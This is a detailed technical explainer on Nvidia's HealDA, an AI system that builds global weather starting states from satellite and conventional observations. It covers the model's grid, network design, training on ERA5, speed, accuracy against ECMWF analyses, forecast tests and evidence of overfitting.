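Next, HealDA assigns the token to a cell on its grid. The grid, called HEALPix, divides the globe into 12 large faces and each face into 64 × 64 cells. That makes 49,152 cells, each about 100 km across. Because the cells all have the same area, a global average doesn't have to weight them by area, as it would on a latitude-longitude grid, where cells shrink towards the poles.

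Within each cell, HealDA averages the tokens from the same satellite and channel:

H(cell, satellite, channel) = mean of all tokens zᵢ with that cell, satellite and channel

Metop-B had also passed over this part of the Atlantic at about 23:30 the evening before, and may have measured 246 K. The two readings average 248 K, which doesn't show whether the air was warming or cooling. But HealDA computes a token from each reading and its time before averaging the tokens, so the other 31 numbers can differ depending on which reading came first. Earlier AI systems first put observations on a grid, and either kept only the latest one in each cell or sorted them into a few time slots. HealDA's average still loses some information when a cell has many readings, and Gupta and colleagues think a more elaborate method might do better.

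Most cells have no reading from a given satellite and channel, and HealDA fills those slots with zeros. It also adds a *mask*, which is 1 if there was a reading and 0 if not, so the network can tell missing data from real values near zero. Each slot now has 33 numbers, so Metop-B's AMSU-A contributes 15 × 33 = 495 numbers to the cell. A second small network turns the slots of all satellites that carry an AMSU-A into 512 numbers.

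The separate slots also let HealDA correct for the systematic errors of individual satellites. ECMWF re-estimates these errors in every analysis. HealDA receives uncorrected readings, and its second network can learn during training that, for example, one satellite's channel reads half a degree too warm. The correction is fixed after training, so HealDA will keep applying it even if the instrument later drifts.

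The mask makes it easy to run the model when instruments are missing. In Nvidia's example, the software looked for a file from each of 18 satellite instruments at each of five times. It found no files for eight of the instruments, probably because they had stopped working years before. HealDA left their slots empty and used the other ten.

### From separate cells to a global state

HealDA has now produced five maps, one for each of the four sounder types and one for the conventional group, each with 512 numbers per cell. It adds them up and divides by the square root of their number:

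F = (F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + F₄ + F₅) / √5

If the five maps vary independently and by similar amounts, their sum varies √5 times as much as any one of them, so dividing by √5 restores the original scale. Gupta and colleagues tried more complex ways to combine the maps but found that they worked no better.

Up to this point, each cell contains information only from observations made inside it. A *vision transformer*, a type of neural network first developed for images, then shares information between the cells. It also receives the height of the land, a map of land and sea, the time of day and the day of the year. It first merges the cells in blocks of 2 × 2, which leaves 12,288 patches about 200 km across. Each of its 24 layers updates every patch with a weighted average of information from all the patches, using weights calculated from the patches' contents. A final step splits the patches back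 into cells.

Here the Metop-B reading affects the estimate in other places. By 18 UTC, six and a half hours after the reading, a westerly wind of 15 metres per second has carried the measured air about 350 km east. 4D-Var computes this movement with a forecast model and uses the covariance matrix B to spread corrections to neighbouring places and other variables. HealDA has neither the forecast model nor the matrix, so the transformer has to learn from examples how far air moves and how a warm layer relates to the pressure and wind around it. It also has to infer temperature from radiation without an observation operator.

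The output has 74 numbers for each cell. Temperature, specific humidity, geopotential and two wind components at 13 pressure levels make up 65 of them. The other nine are temperature at 2 metres, two wind components at both 10 and 100 metres, sea-level pressure, total water vapour in the column of air, sea surface temperature and sea ice concentration. To start a forecast model that works on a quarter-degree grid, the software interpolates these fields to the finer grid, which adds no real detail.

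The transformer has 330 million parameters, down from about a billion during training. Gupta and colleagues took its design from a type of image generator that starts from random noise. They did not want random output, so they fixed the noise input at zero. As a result, some 600 million parameters computed only constants, and after training the team replaced those parameters with the constants.

With the noise switched off, the same observations always produce the same analysis. HealDA therefore provides a single best estimate with no measure of its uncertainty, whereas ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations provides a range of starting states. In an ensemble forecast from HealDA, all members start from the same state, and only the forecast model makes them diverge.

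### Learning from ERA5 without a background

The software documentation, Nvidia's *earth2studio.models.da.HealDA*, describes HealDA as "stateless", meaning it computes each analysis without using the previous one. An error in one analysis therefore cannot carry over into the next. Users can also compute analyses for any dates in any order, while 4D-Var must compute them in sequence.

But HealDA uses no information from observations more than 21 hours old. In the single-temperature example of the 4D-Var cycle, readings from before the last two 12-hour windows supplied a quarter of the information in each analysis. The real share varies with place and weather, and is probably largest where observations are few. If a satellite fails, a background still contains some information from the satellite's earlier measurements, whereas HealDA loses all of it within a day.

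Gupta and colleagues tried giving the network a background. When they ran it in a cycle, with each analysis leading to the next background, the analyses improved by only about 10%, even after a lot of tuning. They judged this too little to justify the extra complexity. The released model still takes in some forecast-model output, because some of its radio occultation inputs turned out to be values that NOAA's software had interpolated from its own background.

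The training is ordinary regression. The network receives the observations for a past moment and produces 74 fields, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to bring those fields closer to ERA5. A Huber loss, which has the same form as the Huber norm in ECMWF's 4D-Var, penalizes the differences. When several different states fit the observations, an estimate somewhere between them has the lowest expected loss, so this kind of training tends to blur fine detail.

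The training data cover 2000 to 2021 at six-hour intervals. Gupta and colleagues did not go further back because few microwave soundings exist from before 2000. They kept 2022 for testing. The network went through the data about 333 times, for a total of 10 million examples. This took 8.3 days on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs, or about 1,600 GPU-hours.

That is a small training run by current AI standards. It was possible only because ECMWF had already run 4D-Var over the whole period to produce ERA5. Training on ERA5 also limits what HealDA can achieve, because a network that learns to reproduce ERA5 learns its errors too. Gupta and colleagues write that outperforming physics-based analyses would require another source of information, such as an accurate simulator of the observations.

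### "Seconds on GPUs instead of hours on supercomputers"

Nvidia claimed in its announcement that the model produces a starting state in "seconds on GPUs instead of hours on supercomputers". The "seconds on GPUs" part is true of the computation. Gupta and colleagues measured 70 milliseconds for the network on one H100 GPU, plus about 0.7 seconds for an ordinary processor to load and prepare the observations. The model needs about 20 GB of GPU memory, so it also runs on cheaper GPUs. FourCastNet3 can then turn the starting state into a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

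These timings assume that the observations are already on the user's own system. In Nvidia's published example, which uses the public software, the analysis took about 3.5 seconds from satellite sounders alone and 7 seconds from conventional observations alone, according to the log. Downloading the observations takes much longer. According to a June 2026 note in Nvidia's code repository, a software change cut the time to fetch them from 49.4 to 38 seconds, and the time for the whole process by 22%. If the whole saving came from the download, the process took about 52 seconds before the change and 40 seconds after it, nearly all of it spent moving data.

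"Hours" slightly exaggerates HealDA's speed advantage. In ECMWF's figures for 2018, neither the ensemble of data assimilations nor the main analysis took much longer than an hour. Gupta and colleagues use the ensemble for their own comparison, but it produces 25 analyses, each far more detailed than HealDA's single analysis and based on more kinds of instrument.

By a rough calculation, ECMWF's ensemble produced about 8,000 times as many values for each variable as HealDA, because its 18 km grid has about 31 times as many points per level, it has about 10.5 times as many levels, and it includes 25 analyses. It used 1,820 nodes for 62 minutes, or 6.8 million node-seconds, against 0.77 GPU-seconds for HealDA, a ratio of almost nine million. HealDA is therefore still about a thousand times faster per value. Some of this advantage comes from the hardware, because an H100 does far more arithmetic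 per second than one of ECMWF's nodes from 2018, especially at the low precision that neural networks can tolerate. The comparison also leaves out the computing needed to produce ERA5 and train the network, although each has to be done only once.

Faster computing doesn't shorten the wait for observations. HealDA normally uses three hours of data from after the analysis time, so its analysis for 12 UTC cannot be ready before 15 UTC. It can also run without the later data, because each observation has its own timestamp. When Gupta and colleagues moved the observation window back to end at the analysis time, the forecasts' CRPS rose by about 3% on average. The forecasts lost about three hours of lead time, which is about as much as they gained by not waiting for the later data.

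In practice the wait would be longer, because observations take time to reach a weather centre and some arrive late. Gupta and colleagues tested HealDA on archived data, which NOAA had already collected and thinned, so their results do not include the effect of late arrivals. Nvidia has since added a source of real-time conventional observations to its software, but HealDA also needs the satellite soundings.

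A centre that already runs 4D-Var would save roughly an hour per forecast by switching to HealDA, but its forecasts would lose up to a day of lead time because the analysis is less accurate. The speed is more useful to users who have no supercomputer and to researchers who need many analyses. At 0.77 seconds each, a year's 1,460 six-hourly analyses take about 19 minutes on one GPU once the observations are on disk, so a researcher could analyse the year with and without a particular satellite in under an hour.

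## How accurate HealDA's analyses are and how forecasts from them perform

Gupta and colleagues tested HealDA on 2022, the year they held out of its training. Its Z500 analyses differed from ERA5 nearly twice as much as ECMWF's did, but the two were about equally close to ERA5 in the lowest 1.5 km of the atmosphere. Forecasts started from HealDA instead of ERA5 lost half a day to a day of lead time, depending on the forecast model.

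### Analysis errors in 2022

HealDA produced an analysis every six hours throughout the year. Gupta and colleagues compared these analyses and ECMWF's operational ones with ERA5 on HealDA's grid of about 100 km. The table gives the RMSE for HealDA and for the average starting state of ECMWF's ensemble. The last row estimates ERA5's own uncertainty, using the spread of its ensemble of analyses from around 2018.

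| | Z500 (m²/s²) | West–east wind at 500 hPa (m/s) | Temperature at 850 hPa (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealDA | 46.6 | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| ECMWF ensemble | 26 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| HealDA's error as a multiple of ECMWF's | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Spread of ERA5's ensemble | – | 0.74 | 0.34 |

Compared with ECMWF's analyses, HealDA's are weakest high in the atmosphere. Their errors for winds and upper-level temperatures are 50–100% larger than those of the analyses that start ECMWF's HRES forecast. The gap shrinks towards the ground, and temperature and wind errors are similar between 850 and 1000 hPa. Humidity errors at 700 hPa, about 3 km up, are also close throughout the year.

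Part of this similarity arises because HealDA's temperature, wind and humidity fields contain less fine detail than ERA5's, which lowers their RMSE. At the scale of high- and low-pressure systems, which matters most for the forecast, HealDA's errors are larger than ECMWF's even for 850 hPa temperature and 700 hPa humidity.

Averaged over the globe, HealDA's fields are not consistently too high or too low, but their average error varies much more from week to week than ECMWF's. Geopotential and sea-level pressure were slightly too high towards the end of 2022. Some of these errors coincide with gaps in the satellite data.

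### Why geopotential is the hardest field

The height of the 500 hPa surface depends on the pressure at the ground and on the temperature of all the air in between, because warm air takes up more room than cold air. If the air between 1000 and 500 hPa is on average 1°C too warm, the geopotential at the top of that layer is too high by

287 × ln(1000/500) × 1 ≈ 199 m²/s²

or about 20 metres of height. (The 287 is the gas constant of dry air, in joules per kilogram per degree.) An error of 1 hPa in sea-level pressure adds roughly another 80 m²/s². HealDA's typical Z500 error of 46.6 is therefore equivalent to an average temperature error of only 0.23°C through five and a half kilometres of air, or to a pressure error of about 0.6 hPa. Its temperature error at the single level of 850 hPa is three times as large as that 0.23°C. A good Z500 analysis requires the temperature errors at different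 heights to cancel almost completely, and a layer that is slightly too warm from bottom to top can ruin it.

HealDA also has little direct information about geopotential. Its conventional inputs include pressure, temperature, humidity and wind, but not geopotential, so the network has to learn from examples how geopotential relates to them. Near the ground, by contrast, stations and buoys measure several of the quantities that HealDA estimates.

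Geopotential also varies over a very large range. Z500 differs by roughly 10,000 m²/s² between the tropics and the coldest polar air, so HealDA's error is less than half a percent of the range. Gupta and colleagues attribute the small-scale noise in HealDA's geopotential, the one field that comes out too rough instead of too smooth, to this range. The Z500 score is the most informative number in the table because Z500 has little fine detail to blur, which makes its score the hardest to improve by smoothing.

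### ERA5 as the reference, and a check against direct measurements

ECMWF's Z500 figure of 26 understates the true error of its analyses because they share many errors with ERA5. If both put the 500 hPa surface 3 metres too low over an empty stretch of ocean, the difference between them there is zero, so the score doesn't include that error.

Using ERA5 as the reference can put ECMWF at a disadvantage near the ground. ECMWF's operational model has newer physics than ERA5's and agrees better with observations there, so some of its departures from ERA5 are improvements that count as errors. HealDA was trained to reproduce ERA5, so it isn't penalized in this way. The equal scores for 850 hPa temperature may therefore overstate HealDA's accuracy relative to ECMWF's. Gupta and colleagues write that a network trained to imitate ERA5 should come closer to it than ECMWF's operational analysis does,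 but HealDA clearly does not for Z500 and the upper winds.

They also compared six-hour forecasts with direct measurements, such as those from weather stations and balloons. They started Nvidia's FourCastNet3 from ERA5 and from HealDA at 06 and 18 UTC, then checked both forecasts against measurements made at 12 and 00 UTC. The test is fair because HealDA and ERA5 both use observations only up to three hours after those starting times, so neither has used the measurements the forecasts are checked against.

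Comparing analyses with direct measurements has its own weaknesses. The measurements come mostly from land and from richer countries, while HealDA probably has most trouble over remote oceans. The mismatch between a point and a grid cell also makes differences between analyses look smaller. For example, if two analyses have temperature errors of 1.0 and 1.2°C, and the mismatch contributes an independent 1.5°C, the measured errors are √(1.0² + 1.5²) = 1.80°C and √(1.2² + 1.5²) = 1.92°C, so a gap of 20% looks like one of 7%. Gupta and colleagues think it unlikely that another reference would change their main conclusions, but they say the true size of the errors remains unclear and needs to be measured more precisely against observations.

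### Swapping the starting state

An analysis is useful if it leads to good forecasts, so the central experiment in the HealDA paper changes only the starting state. Gupta and colleagues chose 128 start times in 2022 and ran the same forecast model twice for each, once from ERA5 and once from HealDA. They did not retrain any of the forecast models, which had all been trained on ERA5 and never on HealDA analyses.

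The researchers first averaged the ERA5 starting states onto HealDA's coarse grid so that both sets had the same level of detail. They then interpolated both to the forecast models' quarter-degree grid, and averaged the forecasts back to the coarse grid to score them against ERA5. All the forecasts started at 06 or 18 UTC, because ERA5 would have had an unfair advantage at 00 and 12 UTC, when it uses observations from up to nine hours after the start time, compared with three hours for HealDA.

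The first model was FourCastNet3, run as a 16-member ensemble. For every variable, the two curves of CRPS against lead time were nearly parallel, and forecasts from HealDA reached the same error up to 12–18 hours earlier than those from ERA5. For Z500, they passed a CRPS of 100 about 10 hours earlier. Another common measure is the time until the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal falls to 0.6, which was 6 to 12 hours shorter with HealDA.

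The error-growth formula predicts parallel curves if HealDA increases only the initial error. If its analyses had also disrupted the forecast model by containing combinations of wind and pressure absent from the model's training data, errors would have grown faster and the curves would have moved apart. The ensemble spread was also the same from both starting states. The largest losses were in geopotential. The relative gap was widest in the first two days, partly because a forecast from ERA5 starts with almost no error when ERA5 is also the reference.

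Two models that produce single forecasts gave similar results. Microsoft's Aurora lost about 12 hours, and FengWu, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lost 18 to 24. FengWu may have lost more because its developers used some of its own earlier forecasts as training inputs. Gupta and colleagues list this among the methods that smooth a model's forecasts and so slow the growth of its measured error. A model whose error grows more slowly loses more hours from the same poor starting state.

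Forecasts from Huawei's Pangu-Weather became unstable over the first three six-hour steps, whether they started from HealDA's analyses or from coarse-grid ERA5 states. Its later forecasts were much worse than those it made from full-resolution ERA5 states. The coarse grid was therefore the problem, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that Pangu-Weather's type of network is sensitive to it. They left the model out of their other comparisons. For FourCastNet3, Aurora and FengWu, full-resolution ERA5 states improved forecasts by only about three hours or less. HealDA's analyses worked without adjustment in these three models, but anyone using them with another model would have to test it first.

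### Against ECMWF's ensemble

Real-time forecasts cannot start from ERA5, so a comparison with ENS, ECMWF's operational ensemble, is closer to the choice a user faces. Gupta and colleagues made this comparison over 128 start times at 00 and 12 UTC and found that FourCastNet3 started from HealDA trailed ENS by less than 24 hours. They also give scores for Atlas, the model behind Nvidia's Earth-2 Medium Range. The figures below all use ERA5 as the reference, and lower is better.

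| | HealDA with FourCastNet3 | HealDA with Atlas | ECMWF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z500 RMSE, day 1 (m²/s²) | 67 | 66 | 47 |
| Z500 RMSE, day 5 (m²/s²) | 325 | 308 | 280 |
| Z500 CRPS, day 1 (m²/s²) | 36.4 | 35.7 | 23.9 |
| Z500 CRPS, day 5 (m²/s²) | 138 | 131 | 115 |
| 850 hPa temperature CRPS, day 5 (°C) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 2-metre temperature CRPS, day 1 (°C) | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 2-metre temperature CRPS, day 5 (°C) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

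With FourCastNet3, the relative Z500 gap narrows from 79% at the start to 43% after one day and 16% after five days. HealDA with FourCastNet3 scores slightly better than ENS for 2-metre temperature on the first day. This lead may not be real, because 2-metre temperature is one of the surface quantities for which comparison against ERA5 puts ECMWF at a disadvantage.

If errors double every day, HealDA's forecasts should trail those of ENS by about 20 hours, since HealDA's initial Z500 error is 46.6/26 = 1.79 times as large and log₂(1.79) = 0.84 days. This agrees with the observed lag of less than 24 hours. The lag seems to be smaller at five days. With FourCastNet3, the error rises from 67 on day 1 to 325 on day 5 and passes the five-day ENS error of 280 between day 4.3 and day 4.6, depending on the interpolation, which is a lag of 9 to 17 hours.

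The agreement with the rule is partly luck, because the calculation contains errors in opposite directions. Forecast errors take longer than a day to double over most of the forecast, and with a doubling time of a day and a half, the same ratio would mean a lag of 30 hours. But the ratio is too high, because the figure of 26 leaves out the errors that ECMWF's analyses share with ERA5. Gupta and colleagues estimate that AI analyses, including HealDA's, have about twice the error of ERA5 itself. If ERA5's own Z500 error is 25, and is independent of how far the other two depart from it, the true errors are about 53 for HealDA and 36 for ENS. The lag is then 13 hours with daily doubling or 20 hours with the slower rate. The forecast models also differ, and FourCastNet3 generally outperforms ENS when it starts from a good analysis, so it probably makes up for some of HealDA's initial error.

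HealDA's ensemble is also at a disadvantage because all its members start from a single state. However accurate that state is, the members differ too little in the first days, which worsens the ensemble's CRPS.

### A second test, on 2023

Seo and colleagues also started Aurora from HealDA on the 24 dates in 2023 they used to compare ERA5 with the American GFS analyses. This test is not independent, because Noah Brenowitz, who helped develop HealDA, also worked on it. However, it covers a different year and includes a physics-based analysis that was available in real time. The table gives the Z500 errors against ERA5, in metres of height.

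| Aurora started from | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 6.0 | 17.7 | 61.3 | 79.1 |
| HealDA | 10.4 | 23.1 | 67.1 | 86.0 |
| GFS | 12.2 | 24.9 | 66.2 | 84.4 |

Aurora's seven-day forecasts from HealDA have about the same error as its forecasts from ERA5 have some 15 hours later. That loss is close to the one of about 12 hours in the 2022 test.

Aurora's forecasts from HealDA's analyses beat those from the GFS analyses by 15% on day 1 and 7% on day 3, then fell behind by 1–2%. The lead also reversed for temperature at 850 hPa and humidity at 700 hPa. HealDA imitates ERA5, Aurora learned from it, and the forecasts are scored against it. All three favour HealDA, most of all at short lead times, so its early lead does not prove that it describes the atmosphere better than the GFS does. The later differences are small for a sample of 24 dates. Overall, Aurora seems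 to make about equally good forecasts from either source. This is a good result for HealDA, although it used archived observations, whereas the American weather service had to produce its analyses on schedule.

### When satellites drop out

HealDA had to work without some of the microwave soundings for 2022, because the archive of observations has many short gaps and some outages of about a month. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the long outages come from mistakes in preparing the archive rather than from satellite failures.

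During the outages, HealDA's errors rose by 5–10% for most fields, and more for geopotential. Some of the sharpest increases in Z500 and 700 hPa humidity errors coincide with the loss of data from the MHS and ATMS sounders, for example in May 2022. By the rule that errors double daily, a 10% larger initial error shortens lead time by about three hours. Gupta and colleagues credit HealDA's masks with keeping the increases small. The overall errors for 2022 include these periods, so HealDA would probably have scored a little better with a complete archive.

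This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because nobody ran the same dates with and without the missing instruments, and the weather changes from month to month. Other sounders were also still working during the outages. In Nvidia's single-date example, the Z500 error rose elevenfold without any sounders, which suggests that HealDA can tolerate losing some of them but not all.

### Background values among the inputs

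Gupta and colleagues designed HealDA to work from observations alone, but after the first version of their paper they discovered that some of HealDA's inputs were not observations. These inputs were temperature and humidity values stored with the radio occultation data in the NOAA archive. NOAA's assimilation software had produced them by interpolating its own background forecast to the location of each measurement, but the team had thought they were derived from the measurements.

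HealDA therefore received values from a physics-based forecast at scattered points around the globe. That forecast contained information from earlier observations, including some from instruments that HealDA does not use. The points were few compared with a full background field, but unlike the sounders, they provided temperature and humidity directly.

To find out how much this mattered, Gupta and colleagues removed every input that was a derived product instead of a direct measurement. This took out the background values and the satellite winds. The winds are based on real measurements, but producing them also requires a weather model. For instance, when the processing derives a wind from a cloud's drift, it uses a short forecast of temperature and moisture to work out the height of the cloud, and therefore of the wind.

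They first withheld these inputs from the finished network, which raised the errors of most fields by 10–20%. The Z500 error rose from 46.6 to 51.6 m²/s². This test exaggerates the value of the inputs, because the network had been trained with them. They then continued training from the released weights for another tenth of the original training, using only direct measurements. The retrained version has a Z500 error of 49.3 m²/s², about 6% above the original, and the errors of other fields are 3–6% higher.

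Forecasts from the retrained version lose another three to six hours. At the Z500 threshold used earlier, a CRPS of 100, they trail the forecasts from ERA5 by 13 hours instead of 10. The background values probably account for only part of this additional loss, since the test also removed the satellite winds. Some of the largest increases in error after the first removal were in near-surface winds, for which satellites that measure sea roughness provide much of the information.

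The discovery hardly changes HealDA's accuracy, but it affects anyone who wants to run HealDA without a physics-based system. The main published scores all come from the original version, and Nvidia's model card for the released weights still lists "derived temperature/humidity profiles" from radio occultation among the inputs. A user without a background would have to leave those values out, and the resulting analyses would be somewhat less accurate than the published ones.

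### Is it the most skilful open AI pipeline?

In January 2026 Nvidia claimed that HealDA and Atlas together give the "most skillful forecasting predictions produced by an open, entirely AI pipeline". The best support for this claim is the accuracy of HealDA's analyses. Their Z500 error is 24% lower than Aardvark Weather's and 41% lower than FuXi Weather's; both are earlier AI systems that start from observations. Gupta and colleagues read the other two systems' scores off published graphs, and the tests used different years and grids, but those differences alone probably do not explain gaps this large.

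The forecast scores are harder to compare. With Atlas, the five-day Z500 error is about a third lower than Aardvark's and a fifth lower than FuXi Weather's, but it is the error of an ensemble average, while the other two systems each produce a single forecast. In a well-calibrated ensemble, one member's error is about √2 times that of the average, which would raise the Atlas figure from 308 to about 436, just below Aardvark's and above FuXi Weather's. This correction is too large because the developers of the other two systems used training methods that make a single forecast resemble an average, so the true advantage lies between the two comparisons.

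According to *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), Aardvark's prepared data and weights are also public, but the weights for its fully tuned version cover only one lead time, and an attempt to reproduce the published station scores with them failed. Huracan, another AI system, has a lower reported CRPS than HealDA with Atlas on every measure that Gupta and colleagues list for both. However, each system is scored against its own analyses, so the figures do not show which is better.

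The model that Nvidia released is not quite "entirely AI", because its inputs include background values. The retrained version comes much closer, and its Z500 analysis error is still a fifth lower than Aardvark's. The claim is therefore plausible for open systems and large-scale flow as of January 2026. It does not cover how the pipeline compares with physics-based forecasting, and HealDA with Atlas was still behind ECMWF's ensemble on every measure in the table above.

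## Why HealDA's errors are concentrated at large scales

Most of HealDA's excess error relative to ECMWF's analyses is in weather patterns about 1,000 km across, the size of a typical high or low. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to *overfitting*: the network partly memorized the weather of its training years instead of learning how to infer it from observations. They have good evidence that overfitting occurs, but it is less certain how much of the error more training data would remove.

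### Splitting the error by size

An *error spectrum* shows how much of an analysis's error belongs to patterns of each size. The calculation expresses a map of the differences between the analysis and ERA5 as a sum of wave patterns on the sphere. Each pattern has a wavenumber ℓ, roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, so its wavelength is about 40,000/ℓ km. At wavenumber 20, the waves are 2,000 km long and each crest or trough is about 1,000 km across. At wavenumber 150, they are 270 km long, or less than three of HealDA's grid cells.

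Each wavenumber has 2ℓ + 1 patterns, and the spectrum gives their average squared amplitude:

C_ℓ = (1/(2ℓ + 1)) Σₘ |a_ℓm|²

where a_ℓm is the amplitude of the error in pattern m. Apart from a constant factor, the squared amplitudes of all the patterns add up to the mean squared error. The RMSE therefore combines all the scales into one number, and two analyses can have the same RMSE with very different spectra. Suppose one analysis of temperature has a mean squared error of 0.20 from large patterns and 0.30 from small ones, while another has 0.35 and 0.15. Both have an RMSE of 0.71°C, but the second has a 32% larger error in its highs and lows.

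HealDA resembles the second analysis. Near wavenumber 20, the scale of highs and lows, its error is larger than that of ECMWF's HRES analysis, even for 850 hPa temperature and 700 hPa humidity. Above wavenumber 150, its error is smaller for every variable except geopotential.

HealDA's advantage at small scales comes from the blurring of fine detail in its fields. If small ripples in the true temperature field have a variance of 1, an analysis with no ripples has a mean squared error of 1 at that scale. An analysis with equally strong ripples that have a correlation of 0.3 with the true ones has a larger error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4. Leaving out such ripples therefore lowers the error whenever their correlation with the true ones would be below 0.5.

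### The errors grow at the usual rate

Large-scale errors harm a forecast most. Highs and lows in the middle latitudes draw their energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles, and errors at that scale grow with them. Missing small-scale detail matters much less because the forecast model soon creates its own. Gupta and colleagues found that FourCastNet3's forecasts from HealDA had almost the same amount of small-scale variation as its forecasts from ERA5, although the HealDA analyses started with less.

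The parallel score curves suggested that forecast errors do not grow faster when the models start from HealDA's analyses, even though these are unfamiliar to the models. The spectra support this, because at each scale the ratio of errors in HealDA-started forecasts to those in ERA5-started forecasts was about the same after 48 hours as after 72.

The comparison leaves out the first 24 hours, when the model adjusts to its new input. A one-time loss of accuracy during that day would raise the later errors by a constant factor, which would look the same as a larger initial error. There is no sign of a large loss, however, since HealDA's relative Z500 deficit against ECMWF's ensemble narrowed over that day.

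Seo and colleagues put more weight on the mismatch with the training data. Their method, DADA, adjusts an analysis until a short forecast from the user's own AI model fits the observations. It substantially reduced the extra error of forecasts started from HealDA, most of all for Z500. They attribute part of this improvement to starting states that suit the forecast model better. But DADA also uses observations from around six hours after the analysis time, while HealDA uses none from more than three hours after, so some of the gain comes from new information. ERA5 is both the training data and the reference for the scores, so a state closer to ERA5 is more like the training data and also more accurate by this measure. The experiment therefore can't separate the two explanations.

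### A training year against the test year

Gupta and colleagues' main evidence for overfitting is that HealDA's error spectra show much lower error at large scales for 2021, a year in its training data, than for 2022, a year outside it. A shortage of instruments cannot explain this difference, because HealDA had no infrared soundings in either year.

The comparison covers only one year of each kind, and 2022 included the long gaps in the satellite data. The published ECMWF spectra average both years, so they do not show whether 2022 was harder to analyse. Still, the gaps raised most errors by only 5–10% while they lasted, which is probably too little to explain a difference that Gupta and colleagues call "striking".

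*Huracan* (Ni, Weyn and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a Microsoft team's system. Its forecasts for 2017, a training year, were drastically better than those for 2024, the test year. The team had already cut the number of parameters twelvefold, partly to prevent overfitting, and does not identify the cause of the overfitting that remained. The comparison used complete forecasts, so some of the overfitting may be in the forecast model. The satellites also changed between 2017 and 2024, which may explain part of the difference.

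The difference between training and test errors overstates what HealDA could gain from more data. Its training error for 2021 is low partly because it memorized that year, which doesn't help with new weather. With more training data, memorizing becomes harder, so the training error rises as the test error falls. The best achievable error lies between the current training and test errors.

### Counting independent examples

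Gupta and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the small number of independent examples. HealDA estimates the whole globe at once from global observations, so each global state is one example. The atmosphere changes little in six hours, so it is reasonable to count one example per day instead of one per six-hourly state. Twenty years then contain about 7,300 examples, and HealDA went through its training data about 333 times.

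A six-hour forecast is a more local task. The processes that dominate error growth move at about 50 metres per second, or roughly 1,000 km in six hours, so the weather over Ireland at noon depends mainly on conditions within 1,000 km at 6 a.m. A forecast model can therefore learn from each region separately. Gupta and colleagues treat each 1,000 by 1,000 km square as a roughly independent example. The Earth's surface holds 510 such squares, and 20 years contain about 29,000 six-hour steps, which gives 15 million examples, or 2,000 times as many as for the analysis.

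Several assumptions make this ratio too high. It counts every six hours for the forecast but only days for the analysis. Neighbouring squares often belong to the same weather system, and a circle with a radius of 1,000 km covers about three squares. The squares also differ from one another, so a model learns little about the Southern Ocean from weather over the Sahara.

However, the analysis at each location depends mainly on observations from part of the globe. HealDA's oldest observations are 21 hours old, and at 50 metres per second their influence spreads about 3,800 km in that time. The globe has the area of about 11 circles of that radius, so a network that used only observations within one such circle would have more examples to learn from. HealDA's transformer can instead combine information from anywhere.

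| Way of counting | Regions | Times in 20 years | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis, whole globe, daily | 1 | 7,300 | 7,300 |
| Analysis, 3,800 km radius, daily | 11 | 7,300 | 80,000 |
| Forecast, 1,000 km radius, daily | 160 | 7,300 | 1.2 million |
| Forecast, 1,000 km squares, six-hourly | 510 | 29,000 | 15 million |

Based on the two middle rows, the forecast still has about 15 times as many examples as the analysis. The argument therefore holds despite its rough assumptions, though the ratio is much smaller.

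For the largest patterns, even 7,300 is too high a count. These patterns also tend to change most slowly, as Brenowitz, Ge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Climate in a Bottle*, which describes an AI generator of weather states and shares several authors with the HealDA paper. The main swings in the westerly winds around each pole take weeks, so 40 years of ERA5 contain only a few hundred of them. The same 40 years contain only a few dozen El Niño events.

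Large patterns also take fewer numbers to describe, which makes them easier to memorize. There are 441 wave patterns up to wavenumber 20, so describing the large-scale part of HealDA's 74 fields takes about 33,000 numbers per state, or 240 million for 7,300 days. Describing the full fields for the same days takes 27 billion. HealDA has 330 million parameters, which suggests that it could memorize much of the large-scale weather and very little of the detail, although networks do not store one number in each parameter.

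### Adding a background

With a six-hour forecast as a background, HealDA's task would be more like a forecast model's. The forecast already gets most of the large-scale flow right, so the network would only have to correct it, and corrections are spread more evenly across scales than the weather itself. But Gupta and colleagues obtained a 10% improvement with a background, which would lower the Z500 error only to about 42 m²/s² and gain less than four hours of lead time if errors double daily. They also point out that Huracan overfits despite using a background.

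A newer Chinese system, described in *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), did much better with a background. Its assimilation network trained on only about five years of observations, some of them simulated, but the system's analyses beat those of the American GFS on most variables. In the lower atmosphere, its 12-hour forecasts were closer to direct measurements than those of HRES. The system's forecast model had first trained on 37 years of ERA5, so its backgrounds drew on a much longer record. Xu and colleagues then trained the two networks together through four consecutive cycles, which taught the assimilation network to correct the system's own forecast errors.

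This suggests that an AI system can produce good analyses without more than 20 years of observations. However, FuXiWeather2 also uses infrared soundings and learned from direct measurements as well as ERA5, so its results don't isolate the effect of the background. Like HealDA, it is less accurate than ECMWF higher in the atmosphere. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because it has fewer upper-air observations, and mention aircraft reports and winds from cloud tracking as possible additions. HealDA already uses both and still has its largest errors there, so those observations alone may not be enough.

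### More years of training data

Gupta and colleagues think more training data is the best way forward. They cite *ACE*, in which Watt-Meyer, Dresdner and colleagues (2023) trained an AI model to imitate a physics-based climate model. The AI model clearly overfitted when trained on 10 years of simulated weather, but not when trained on 100 years.

ACE is only loosely comparable to HealDA. It predicts the next six hours, a task that should overfit less, and only its stratospheric variables overfitted. Watt-Meyer and colleagues were not surprised, because the stratosphere changes more slowly than the air below. That fits the argument about slow patterns, but it is little help in estimating how many years of data an analysis network needs. The 10-year model also went through its data 75 times and the 100-year model only 15 times, so repetition may explain part of the difference. A more direct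 test would be to train HealDA on 5, 10 and 20 years of data and see whether its large-scale error on new weather is still falling at 20.

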